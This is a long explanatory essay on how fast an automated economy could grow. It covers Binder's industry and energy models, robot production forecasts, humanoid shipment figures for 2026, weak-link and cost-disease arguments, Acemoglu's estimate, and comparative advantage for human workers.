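Cutting the investment from 13% of output to 0.1% makes it 130 times smaller but only triples the wait, because most of the growth comes from reinvestment. In the United States, 0.1% of output is roughly $30 billion a year, which a single large company could afford. If the model is right, an industrial build-out would need only a few rich investors who were willing to wait, rather than the support of a whole society.

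Binder chose 13% as an upper limit because that is about what Americans now spend on buildings, equipment and housing. The limit is generous because much of that spending replaces things that have worn out. Diverting all of it would let the old economy's buildings and machines deteriorate, yet the model assumes that its output holds steady. The model also assumes that the automated sector grows at full speed from the first day. A $30 billion sector couldn't contain its own chip plants, mines and power stations, so it would have to buy many of its parts from industries growing more slowly.

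### Industry by industry

Binder's more detailed model divides the American economy into 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to build more, but can't cut the supply of any consumer product below today's level. Foreign trade stays as it is, and every industry keeps its present methods, except that robots and computers do the work.

Machinery and metals double within months, because the country makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities take longest, because they are already a large part of the economy and new power stations need a lot of equipment. Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything else needs energy. Utilities double in 2.4 years if factories run round the clock, new equipment starts work immediately and consumption stays at today's level.

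This takes longer under more realistic assumptions. The next table shows how long utilities take to double and quadruple their output, depending on the construction lag and the most that people are willing to save.

| Highest share of output saved | Average lag | Twice today's output | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | Six months | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
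| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% | Six months | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 10 years |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible for the first doubling. With half of output saved and a six-month lag, the second takes another 2.3 years, because by then the country has many more factories that make equipment. Saving more than about 70% doesn't speed up the first doubling, since the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster, however much money people offer them.

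These times are closer to the fastest the equipment would allow than to a forecast. A real economy has no planner who knows years ahead how many transformers it will need, and the model assumes that automated factories work well from the start. Binder points out that the model also ignores a head start, since firms would probably have shifted towards robots and capital goods before automation was complete. This might shorten the times by a year or two, but only if investors correctly anticipated full automation.

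In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder expects the build-out to make physical goods more expensive at first, because investors would bid against each other for machinery and builders. Factories that are now idle would reopen, and they might hire more people while the boom lasted. Anyone who had stopped saving for retirement because they expected goods to be nearly free soon could struggle for a few years.

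### How fast robot production could grow

Binder's model has about 20 million robots in its fourth year and hundreds of millions by its eighth. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examined how quickly factories could increase robot production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They assumed that human managers and workers would run the expansion without any help from the robots.

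One method uses wartime production as a guide. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. In the most comparable cases, a sudden rise in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar increase would bring humanoid robot production to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030.

Their other method starts from what the factories would need, and gives lower figures. A new plant takes six to nine months to build in China if money is unlimited, but two years or more in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 construction workers and between 40,000 and 120,000 permanent staff. These numbers are large but not extraordinary for the car industry.

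The scarcest part of a humanoid robot is the reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The design that Denain and Rivière costed uses six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them went to humanoids. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, since their tolerances are in micrometres and they don't need dust-free rooms. Denain and Rivière judge 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

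The lower figures deserve more weight because they account for a part that could run out. They also help in judging bolder claims. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the world's car factories, if converted, might produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. At six planetary reducers each, even 100 million robots would need 600 million reducers, 200 times what the world makes now. Car plants could be ready to assemble robots long before suppliers could provide enough reducers.

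Binder's total of 20 million robots by the fourth year is near the top of the range that Denain and Rivière's figures allow. If production reached 5 to 10 million robots a year after three years and then doubled over the next year, factories would make 7 to 14 million in the fourth year, plus several million made earlier. Binder's total also includes machines simpler than humanoids, such as arms on wheeled bases, which need fewer reducers.

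### What factories produced in 2026

Actual production is still tiny by comparison, though it is growing about as fast as these scenarios require. Denain and Rivière estimate that makers produced 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, a trend that would give 64,000 in 2026. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports Counterpoint Research's count of more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than triple the 2025 estimate but slightly below the trend.

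Forecasters have tended to underestimate sales of humanoid robots. According to Fortune (2026), Morgan Stanley expected China to sell about 28,000 humanoids in 2026. Since Chinese firms make the great majority of the world's humanoids, they probably passed that figure by September.

| | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Production in 2025 | 16,000 |
| Likely shipments in 2026 | About 54,000 |
| Clearly achievable by the end of 2030, after a jump in demand | 1.5–3 million |
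| Plausible by the end of 2030, after a jump in demand | 5–10 million |
| Wartime growth rates, by the end of 2030 | 10–30 million |

Without a jump in demand, growth could be much slower. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 shipments in 2030, about a third of the lowest figure that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after such a jump.

Most of these machines don't yet do work that helps build more machines. In Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), entertainment, data collection and research account for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of the year, manufacturing for 13% and logistics for 5%. Parks, shops and other public places provided most of the growth in the third quarter. Robots used for purposes such as performing tea ceremonies for tourists count as shipments but don't add to industrial capacity.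 The figures are therefore good evidence that manufacturers can expand quickly, but not that the robots can replace the people who make them.

Tesla's difficulties support the same conclusion. It started producing its Optimus humanoid robot on a line in California in October (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). Musk had told analysts in the summer that Optimus would be the company's hardest product to scale, because every part is new and no supply chain exists for it (Interesting Engineering, *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check*, 2026). By September Tesla was building several hundred a week, and its suppliers couldn't keep up, Lambert reported. At 400 a week, Tesla would need 48 years to make the million robots in Musk's pay package.

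### Human hands under AI direction

In a research note for Forethought that they describe as rough, Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human manual workers, so a boom could begin before capable robots exist. In the second, robots replace those workers, and factories can reproduce without people. In the third, machines shrink towards the scale of atoms, where they can build much faster.

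The early stage requires AI that can plan and instruct, but not robots that can handle slippery fabric. A worker might wear a camera and a microphone while an AI watches and advises. A former accountant could fit pipes with the AI explaining each joint as an expert plumber would. The AI could also compare thousands of workers' methods and reorganise the whole site around the best ones.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and that twice as many people would do manual work because AI would have taken over the office jobs. Multiplying these gives a 12-fold increase, which they round down to 10. In the forum version of the Forethought note, they say this increase could happen within a few years.

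A tenfold increase looks too high. The best firms are productive partly because they have the best workers and equipment, so multiplying the gain for workers by the gain for firms counts some of the gain twice. Doubling a steel mill's workforce also can't double its output if the furnace is already full. Binder later estimated that better management could achieve far less. In a typical American manufacturing industry, plants at the 90th percentile produce about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap, which would raise output by little more than a tenth.

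The direction of the effect is easier to defend than its size. If AI can design a factory in an afternoon but can't build it, investors will want more builders. 80,000 Hours similarly expects an early boom in wages for tasks that AI can't yet do, including many manual jobs. But displaced office workers would compete for the same jobs, so rising demand for builders might not raise their wages.

### Factories without offices

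The scenario so far assumes that robots only take over today's jobs in today's factories. Binder also calculated how fast the economy could grow if firms redesigned production for a world with cheap robots but no new inventions. His main estimate is a continuous growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, at which the economy would double every four to eight months.

He is most confident about removing what exists only because people work there, such as offices, a payroll department, driver's cabs and lunches. This raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year.

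Firms could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is worth its price in an economy growing at 2% a year. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow a billionfold over those 30 years, so the machine would be a negligible part of industry for almost all of its life. Firms would do better to build two cheap machines now and replace them later. This reasoning is sound, but the size of the gain is uncertain, because the estimates of how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become are from an AI model that had no data on real designs. A foundation, for example, has to support the building above it even if the building is only meant to last a few years.

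Old production methods could become useful again too. A steel mill in 1947 might have employed fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it needed less machinery for each tonne of steel. Rising wages made the old method too expensive, but it would become worthwhile again if robots and computers did the same work at about 8% of a human wage, as Binder estimates. For 97 products that he could compare across American tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, he had a computer choose the cheapest method.

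| Production methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, with the fastest proven construction times | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, without offices and other provision for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also using old recipes for goods measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Old recipes for all 97 products, better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | About 5 months |

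The estimates become less reliable towards the bottom of the table. A tonne of aluminium in 1963 was much like a tonne today, but Binder compares many machines only by their inflation-adjusted value. Choosing the cheapest of five recipes also tends to select errors, because a mistake in the old records can make a recipe look cheapest. There is an opposite bias too, because the method requires a 1947 mill to use 1947 construction and law firms, while a real firm could combine the best of each period.

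Delays also limit growth more as it speeds up. In a one-product economy with a six-month lag, doubling the output of every machine raises the growth rate by about 70% if it starts at 0.4 a year, but by only 50% if it starts at 1.1. The figures in the table also don't allow for consumption. With the saving formula that Binder applied to today's methods, a maximum rate of 1.5 a year falls to 0.93, so the economy would double every nine months instead of every five and a half.

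### Energy payback

However industry makes its goods, it needs energy to build its energy supply. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, so it repays its energy in ten days. Even if its owner uses all the energy to make more panels, the number of panels can grow by only a tenth a day, which means it takes about a week to double. In general, an economy's growth rate can't exceed one divided by the energy payback time.

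Binder calculates that today's solar farms take 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build them, including the energy that goes into the factories and machines behind them. An economy that runs on solar power therefore can't grow faster than 0.64 a year. Allowing for everything else the economy has to build lowers this limit to 0.48, a doubling time of 17 months. With today's mix of fuels, the same economy could grow at 1.15 a year and double in seven months. Doubling every four to eight months therefore requires either a lot of fossil fuel or a much better way of generating electricity.

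Binder worked out how much better it could be. Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive outdoors for decades, so he designed one, with help from an AI model, to last a single year. It is a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll across the ground and staple down. Cheap batteries made from iron ore store power for the night. Including a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system generates as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. When he also counts the factories that make it and the time they take to build, its output could double in 16 days. Across his four designs, the minimum doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month.

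The physics behind this is much better established than the engineering. Chemists know the minimum energy needed to make aluminium or plastic, and the best aluminium smelters use only about twice that. But manufacturers don't yet make the film's light-absorbing layers at scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, while the design needs it to last a year. An industry doubling every 16 days would reach about five times the world's present power use in about six weeks, and known reserves of iodine and caesium would then run out. Producers could extract more iodine from seawater, and engineers might find a design without caesium.

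More importantly, this is a limit on energy production, not an estimate of how fast the whole economy could grow. Even if energy were free, the economy with today's fuels would grow at only about 1.5 a year instead of 1.15, because it would also have to reproduce its machine tools and steel mills. Chips would be harder still, because an advanced chip spends about 90 days in the plant. If the economy doubled every 16 days, plants would have to start enough chips for an economy about 50 times its current size. Chip making is a small industry at today's growth rates, but it wouldn't stay small if it had to produce that far ahead. Binder considers it plausible that robots, vehicles and chips would limit growth more than energy.

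### Tiny workshops, bacteria, flies and rats

Making everything smaller could shorten production times. An engineer who commented on Binder's work imagined a machine shop at one fifth of normal size. Its tools would have a fifth as far to travel, so many processes would take a fifth as long, and the engineer estimated that the shop could copy itself in about five weeks. Parts a fifth as long, wide and tall have 1/125 of the mass, so the shop's products would be of little direct use. But the small shops could multiply first and then build larger ones.

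This idea is interesting, but there is very little evidence for it. The engineer acknowledged that ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way. Smaller parts also need finer tolerances, since an error of a hundredth of a millimetre matters five times as much in a gear a fifth of the size. The estimate covers only a machine shop and leaves out the chip plants and refineries that supply it.

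Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for an upper limit on speed. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. They prefer flies and rats as comparisons because these animals have brains and can behave in fairly complex ways, while bacteria may be too simple to build up to complex machines.

Flies and rats show that something with a brain and moving parts can reproduce within weeks. But they eat food that other organisms have made, which gives them an advantage similar to that of a robot assembled from finished parts. Algae make their own sugar from air and sunlight and double within hours, but they can't make steel or carry electricity across a country. No known organism both lives on raw materials and makes anything like the range of products that industry does. The comparison makes it conceivable that some future machine could double in weeks, but it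 doesn't show that anyone could build one.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the economy to approach such speeds because production becomes cheaper with experience. They think the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, the following three would take three months each, and so on. After twelve doublings, which would take just over five and a half years, the doubling time would have fallen to about three weeks.

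Extrapolating this far is risky. The historical cost data come from industries that had decades to learn, and doubling a factory's output in three weeks leaves little time to find out what went wrong. Cheaper robots wouldn't be enough either, since robots are only a small part of what an automated economy has to build. Power stations, mines and buildings would have to become cheaper at the same pace. Production data support a doubling time of about a year, and plausible changes to known methods could shorten it to four to eight months. The case for doubling in weeks rests on a limit for one industry and an analogy with animals.

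### Permits, grid connections and refusal

All of these calculations describe what builders could do if nobody stopped them. For his faster scenarios, Binder removes the time firms spend waiting for official approval. He also leaves out queues for equipment. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, but a buyer may wait years for one because manufacturers have a backlog of orders.

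Both kinds of delay would affect electricity, which is already the slowest part of the build-out. In Binder's model, every extra six months of construction lag adds roughly a year and a half to the first doubling. If rules about safety or access to the grid left finished power stations idle for a year, the first doubling would take about seven years instead of four. Some factories could avoid the grid by generating their own power, but they would still need land and permission to build.

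Waiting for a permit slows growth less than slow construction does, because no steel or machinery is tied up in the meantime and a firm can apply years ahead. A limit on the number of permits is more serious. If officials can approve only 100 power stations a year, the country gains 100 a year, even if industry wants 2,000. Growth then stops compounding, as it does for a factory that depends on a fixed supply of outside parts. To avoid this, officials would have to double their annual approvals every year or two, perhaps with AI doing the paperwork, and the public would have to accept the results.

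The public might not accept such rapid growth. American voters have already rejected nearly every local data-centre proposal, and an economy that doubled every two years would need far more land than data centres do, for mines, factories and solar farms. 80,000 Hours mentions the possibility that governments keep robots out of so many tasks that the industrial explosion never starts.

Binder replies that somebody else would go ahead. If one American state bans the robots, investors will build in another. If the United States abstains and China doesn't, China ends up with a much larger industrial base. An agreement between the two would also have to prevent every other country from obtaining the technology, and the temptation to break it would last as long as the ban.

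This argument is strong between great powers. A country whose industry doubled every 26 months would produce about 25 times as much after ten years, while a rival growing at 2% a year would produce 22% more. Few governments would accept that gap with an enemy. They accept smaller disadvantages more readily. Germany, for example, closed its last nuclear power stations while other countries were building new ones.

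The argument is weaker where it relies on a small country going ahead when others refuse. Such a country would need advanced chips, reducers and machine tools, which come from only a few places. Until that changes, a handful of governments could slow everyone else by withholding them. These export controls would work only if the United States and China both took part, and they would weaken as other countries learned to make the parts. Rivalry therefore makes a permanent worldwide refusal unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a delay of many years, which would matter to anyone relying on Musk's timetable.

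## How far a few unautomated tasks would hold back growth

An automated economy could double every year or two only if machines can do every task that production needs. Many economists expect that machines will be unable to do some tasks for a long time, and think that even a few such tasks would keep growth modest. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such tasks weak links because they limit total output, as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain.

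### The limit when every task is necessary

Suppose a firm's 100 workers build ten houses a year, and every house needs the same amounts of design, paperwork, bricklaying and wiring. Machines then take over, at no cost, the tasks that occupied 30 of the workers. If those 30 leave, the firm still builds ten houses a year, because the other 70 get no more done than before. If they move to the remaining tasks instead, 100 people do work that used to need 70, and the firm builds about 14.3 houses a year.

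If machines take over a share x of the work, people can put 1/(1 − x) times as many hours into each remaining task, so output can rise by at most that factor. The limit is 1.43 when x is 30%, 20 when x is 95% and 100 when x is 99%. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* applies this limit to cognitive work, which it puts at 30% or more of the American economy. If AI took over that 30% within ten years, it would add at most 3.6% a year to growth, and the extra growth would then stop.

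Output stays further below the limit if the machines aren't free. If machines do 95% of the work at a tenth of the old cost, output rises by a factor of 1/(0.05 + 0.095), or about 7, instead of 20.

The limit is higher if tasks can partly replace one another. A builder with unlimited free design work might find designs that need less bricklaying, for example. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), measures how far this is possible. It is zero when tasks are needed in fixed proportions. If all the work is human at first and the machines are free, the largest possible gain is

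(1/(1 − x))^(1/(1 − σ))

when the freed workers move to the remaining tasks. When they can't, the exponent is σ/(1 − σ). The table shows how many times larger output can become.

| Share of work machines take over | σ = 0, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers can't move | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 20 | 3.6 | 72 | 400 |
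| 99% | 100 | 7.2 | 720 | 10,000 |

The limit disappears as σ approaches one. When σ is below one, the limit depends heavily on whether workers freed by automation can do the remaining jobs.

### Cost disease

Weak links limit growth and also change prices. Imagine 110 workers who can each make one shirt or give one haircut an hour, and customers who want equal numbers of both. At first, 55 people make shirts and 55 cut hair. If shirtmaking becomes ten times as productive, ten workers can make 100 shirts an hour while the other 100 give 100 haircuts, so output rises by 82%. A second tenfold improvement in shirtmaking raises output by only another 9%.

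Hairdressers have become no faster, but salons have to match factory wages to keep them. After the first improvement, a haircut therefore costs as much as ten shirts, and haircuts' share of spending rises from half to 91%. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that playing a string quartet took as many musicians as ever, while musicians' pay rose with everyone else's.

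Computers have followed the same pattern as the shirts. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s. But because computing became cheap faster than firms found uses for it, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%.

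A 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones shows how growth can stay steady while machines take over almost all tasks. People do all the tasks at first, and each year machines take over a constant fraction of those that remain. This moves income from workers to machine owners, but machines also become more plentiful and cheaper, which moves income back towards the tasks that still need people. According to slides on the model, the two effects can balance, so that labour's share of income stays high even when machines do 99% of tasks. With σ at 0.3, automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year would raise output per person by about 2.9% a year. Growth could still explode in this model if AI fully automated both production and research.

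### How long the delay lasts

Jones and Tonetti tested these ideas on American data from 1950 to 2023. Official statistics don't record which tasks machines do, so they had ChatGPT's research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

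Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. But if machines had improved just as fast while doing only the tasks they did in 1950, productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower.

The two economists call their measurement of automation "heroic", and the results depend on it. Halving ChatGPT's estimate of how fast tasks moved to machines cuts the machines' advantage from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The economists' figure of 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks has better support. Most studies put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and in this framework the elasticity between tasks must be lower.

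They then simulated a future in which automation and research speed up each other. In the slower version, machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration. In the faster version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, so the model no longer describes a real economy at that point, though growth has become extremely fast by then.

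If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth in both versions eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their own work. In the slower version, though, growth would look the same for the next 75 years with or without that 3%. Until then, it depends on how fast machines take over the other tasks.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, but the speed of automation seems at least as important. At 1.7% a year, it takes about 41 years to halve the number of tasks that still need people. Windows on Theory considers the number halving every six months, the same rate it assumes for AI's progress on longer software tasks. An industry would then go from half automated to 97% automated in two years. The post calls this assumption extremely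 aggressive, partly because it ignores slow adoption. But automation could be much slower than that and still far faster than in any of Jones and Tonetti's simulations. For this reason, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper it discusses.

Jones has also worked on faster scenarios. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) looks ahead to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year.

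In *AI and explosive growth redux*, a simulation model built by the research group Epoch AI produces even faster growth, which can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Part of the difference from the limit of 1.43 is that the limit applies to the total rise in output, while 20% is a yearly rate. If free machines took over 30% of human work within three years, output could grow by 13–19% a year during those years, based on the first and third columns of the table. Growth would then slow sharply unless automation continued.

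### Acemoglu's 1%

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, reached a much lower figure by assuming that AI would take over few tasks. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small saving raises productivity in proportion to the share of the economy it affects. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists his inputs beside those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula.

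| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Each result is the product of the four numbers above it. Acemoglu's first two numbers mean that AI affects less than 5% of all work. Higher productivity also encourages investment, which brings the gain in GDP to between 1% and 1.5%. In June 2026, Acemoglu still put the share of tasks at about 5%, according to Lichtenberg (2026).

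The estimate fits the economy so far. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on national productivity is still small and that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

The assumption about tasks has held up much worse. Binder objects that it essentially freezes AI's abilities at their 2023 level for ten years, and the rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores shows how much AI has improved since then. If AI could affect half of all tasks and 60% of those were worth automating, as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, Acemoglu's other two inputs would give a gain of 4.3% instead of 0.66%. The formula also can't represent full automation, because the theorem behind it holds only for small changes. Even if AI did every task at no cost, Acemoglu's figure for the labour share would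 cap the gain at 53.5%.

### Workers who change jobs

Binder replies to the weak-link argument that workers replaced by machines can move to the tasks machines can't do. If one task in twenty still needs people, that work occupies about 8 million of America's 164 million workers at the start. The other 156 million can join them as production expands, so output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. An economy doubling every 26 months would take more than nine years to grow that much, and Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then.

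This is the calculation in the first column of the table, and it is sound if people can learn the remaining work. Most adults could learn to unload a van in a day. But an accountant would need about ten years to become a surgeon, so if the remaining task is surgery, the economy is closer to the column where workers can't move. Jones and Tonetti's most striking examples also assume that workers don't move. They calculate that GDP would rise by less than a fifth if machines became infinitely productive in half of all paid work, which they use to represent cognitive jobs. The gain would be considerably larger if the freed workers could take up the remaining jobs. This objection doesn't apply to their simulated growth paths, where workers move and growth is slow because machines take over tasks slowly.

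### Industries that don't need the laggards

The 1/(1 − x) limit assumes that the economy is a single production line on which every product has to pass through the slowest station. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a reply to the Windows on Theory post, argues instead that industries form a network, and that a group that supplies all its own needs can expand even if the rest of the economy stands still. Steel mills, power stations and robot factories need one another's products but not haircuts, so hairdressing could remain entirely human without slowing them down. It therefore isn't what Restrepo calls a bottleneck task, one that has to expand or become ever more valuable for output to keep growing.

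One commenter on that post objects that a self-sufficient group would have to be as large as a big country's economy. It would contain most industries, so the limit would apply inside it almost as before. Another commenter points out that nearly every industry still depends on labour.

Both points are correct about today's economy, but the second supports the reply as much as it undermines it, because capable robots would supply the labour. The first objection matters more. If safety inspection had to be done by humans and made up 1% of the work in heavy industry, that industry could grow a hundredfold by employing its former workers as inspectors, but would then have to wait for more inspectors. A human task outside the group would not limit growth in this way. Which tasks resist automation therefore matters more than how many do.

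### How Britain stopped depending on land

Economies have become less dependent on a scarce input before. *Explosive growth from substitution* draws on a 2025 study of British economic history by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson. Before the Industrial Revolution, land limited production because it supplied food, firewood and fodder for working animals. Population, wages and the stock of capital all grew quickly after 1750. If production had still needed as much land, rents would have soared, but they stayed almost flat, so land must have become less important. The obvious explanation is that steam engines let coal replace fuel and fodder grown on land.

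AI could do the same for labour, but the post acknowledges that labour has far more uses than farmland and that labour's share of income hasn't fallen much in the 2020s. It proposes measuring the share of AI's cost, from chip design to electricity, that still goes to wages. If that share falls while AI's part of the economy grows, labour is losing economic importance as land did. Nobody has yet seriously estimated that share.

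The British case is also weak evidence that growth would be fast. Incomes in the West at first grew by only about three quarters of a percent a year, according to a passage that Windows on Theory quotes. This was much faster than in earlier centuries, when incomes had hardly grown, but it would count as stagnation today.

### More goods without much more GDP

Output of machine-made goods could double every year while measured GDP grew slowly. To calculate real GDP growth, statisticians weight the growth in each product's output by its share of spending. If machine-made goods account for 40% of spending and their output doubles, they add roughly 40 percentage points to growth that year. If they have become so cheap that they account for only 1% of spending, another doubling adds about one point.

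Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that standard theory allows explosive growth, but argue that several conditions would have to hold together. People would have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce, automation would have to be fast and economy-wide, firms would need customers for the output, and AI would have to speed up research without causing ruinous cyberattacks. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Even 4.7% a year would double income in 15 years.

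Their condition about spending is a good reason to doubt forecasts of GDP, but it matters less for those of physical output. Binder accepts that human services would become expensive relative to goods, and he doesn't convert his results into GDP. A country's military strength and supply of houses depend on what it builds, whatever the price. GDP might still grow quickly if the owners of machines reinvested most of their income, because GDP includes spending on new factories. It is more likely to grow slowly while factories boom if the owners spend their money on human services.

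### Automated research

Binder's growth rates do not depend on new inventions, so automating research would accelerate growth further. New ideas raise output, and higher output pays for more research, but ideas also become harder to find. Jones and Tonetti assume that each time the stock of ideas doubles, research has to expand eightfold to keep the stock growing at the same rate. Growth therefore explodes if doubling the stock raises output, and research spending with it, more than eightfold. In their slower version, a doubling eventually raises output about sevenfold, just below that threshold, while in the faster version it raises output about seventyfold. They name Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek among the economists who have explored explosive growth from automating research and production together. But research also has weak links. Windows on Theory explains that if AI takes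 over the tasks that fill 90% of a researcher's time and people still do the rest, each researcher can get at most ten times as much done.

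## What human work is worth when computers can do it

Tasks that machines can't do would keep some human work valuable. But people might keep well-paid jobs even if machines were better at everything, because a computer that is busy with one job can't do another. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion post that he republished with clarifications in 2026. He imagines a one-hour doctor's appointment in which a certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value and a human doctor $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so it is better for the human to see the patient if they have nothing more valuable to do.

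Economists say the human has a comparative advantage in medicine. This means the human gives up less to practise it than the computer would, even if the computer is better at it.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose a server and a doctor can both design circuits and diagnose patients, and the server is much faster at both.

| | Designs per hour | Diagnoses per hour | Designs given up for each diagnosis |
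|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Doctor | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The server's owner gives up 10 designs for each diagnosis the server makes, while the doctor gives up only half a design. The doctor should therefore diagnose patients and leave the designs to the server. Both gain if the owner gives the doctor more than half a design but fewer than 10 designs for each diagnosis.

At two diagnoses an hour, the doctor could earn anything from 1 to 20 designs an hour. That is $10 to $200 if a design sells for $10, but only 10 cents to $2 if designs become so plentiful that they sell for 10 cents. Comparative advantage guarantees that some price benefits both sides, but that price may be too low for the doctor to live on. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 forum post, likewise objects that the principle does not determine wages, the number of jobs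 or who receives the gains.

Smith accepts much of this. He calls plentiful, well-paid jobs possible rather than guaranteed, and his case depends on machines being limited by something people don't need for their work, such as compute. Energy and land don't meet that condition because people need them too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they competed with other uses for city land and for the time of the people who looked after them, and their numbers collapsed.

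The doctor's wage also depends on how many servers there are. As servers are added, designs become plentiful and each diagnosis buys more of them. Once a diagnosis is worth 10 designs, server owners start selling diagnoses too, so the price can't rise any further, however many more servers are added. The doctor then earns 20 designs an hour, which is the top of the range and a fifth of what a server earns.

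Some of Smith's readers objected that compute would become too cheap for any of this to matter. He replied that a richer society would demand more from AI, so the value of its best uses would rise without limit. He is right that compute always has some alternative use. But its value rises without limit only if the value of its best uses grows faster than the supply of compute, and the most detailed model of the question implies that it doesn't.

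### Restrepo's model

Restrepo extends the reasoning to a whole economy. For each kind of work,

amount done = human labour + compute/α

where α (alpha) is the compute needed to do as much of the work as one person does. In the example above, α is a fifth of a server for diagnosis and a hundredth of a server for design. For physical work, "compute" can stand for a bundle of computing power and energy. Output depends on the amounts of all kinds of work, with constant returns to scale.

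The model assumes that AGI arrives, so that α becomes finite for every kind of work and eventually settles at a fixed level. It also assumes that total compute grows without limit. In support of the second assumption, Restrepo points out that the world's computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and has grown about a thousandfold again since.

In *Discussion*, a commentary on the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this growth will last. The smallest features on chips are approaching atomic scale, and the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. Those figures are old and leave out the specialised chips that AI uses. Factories can also make more chips even if each one stops improving, although compute would then be more expensive and full automation would take longer.

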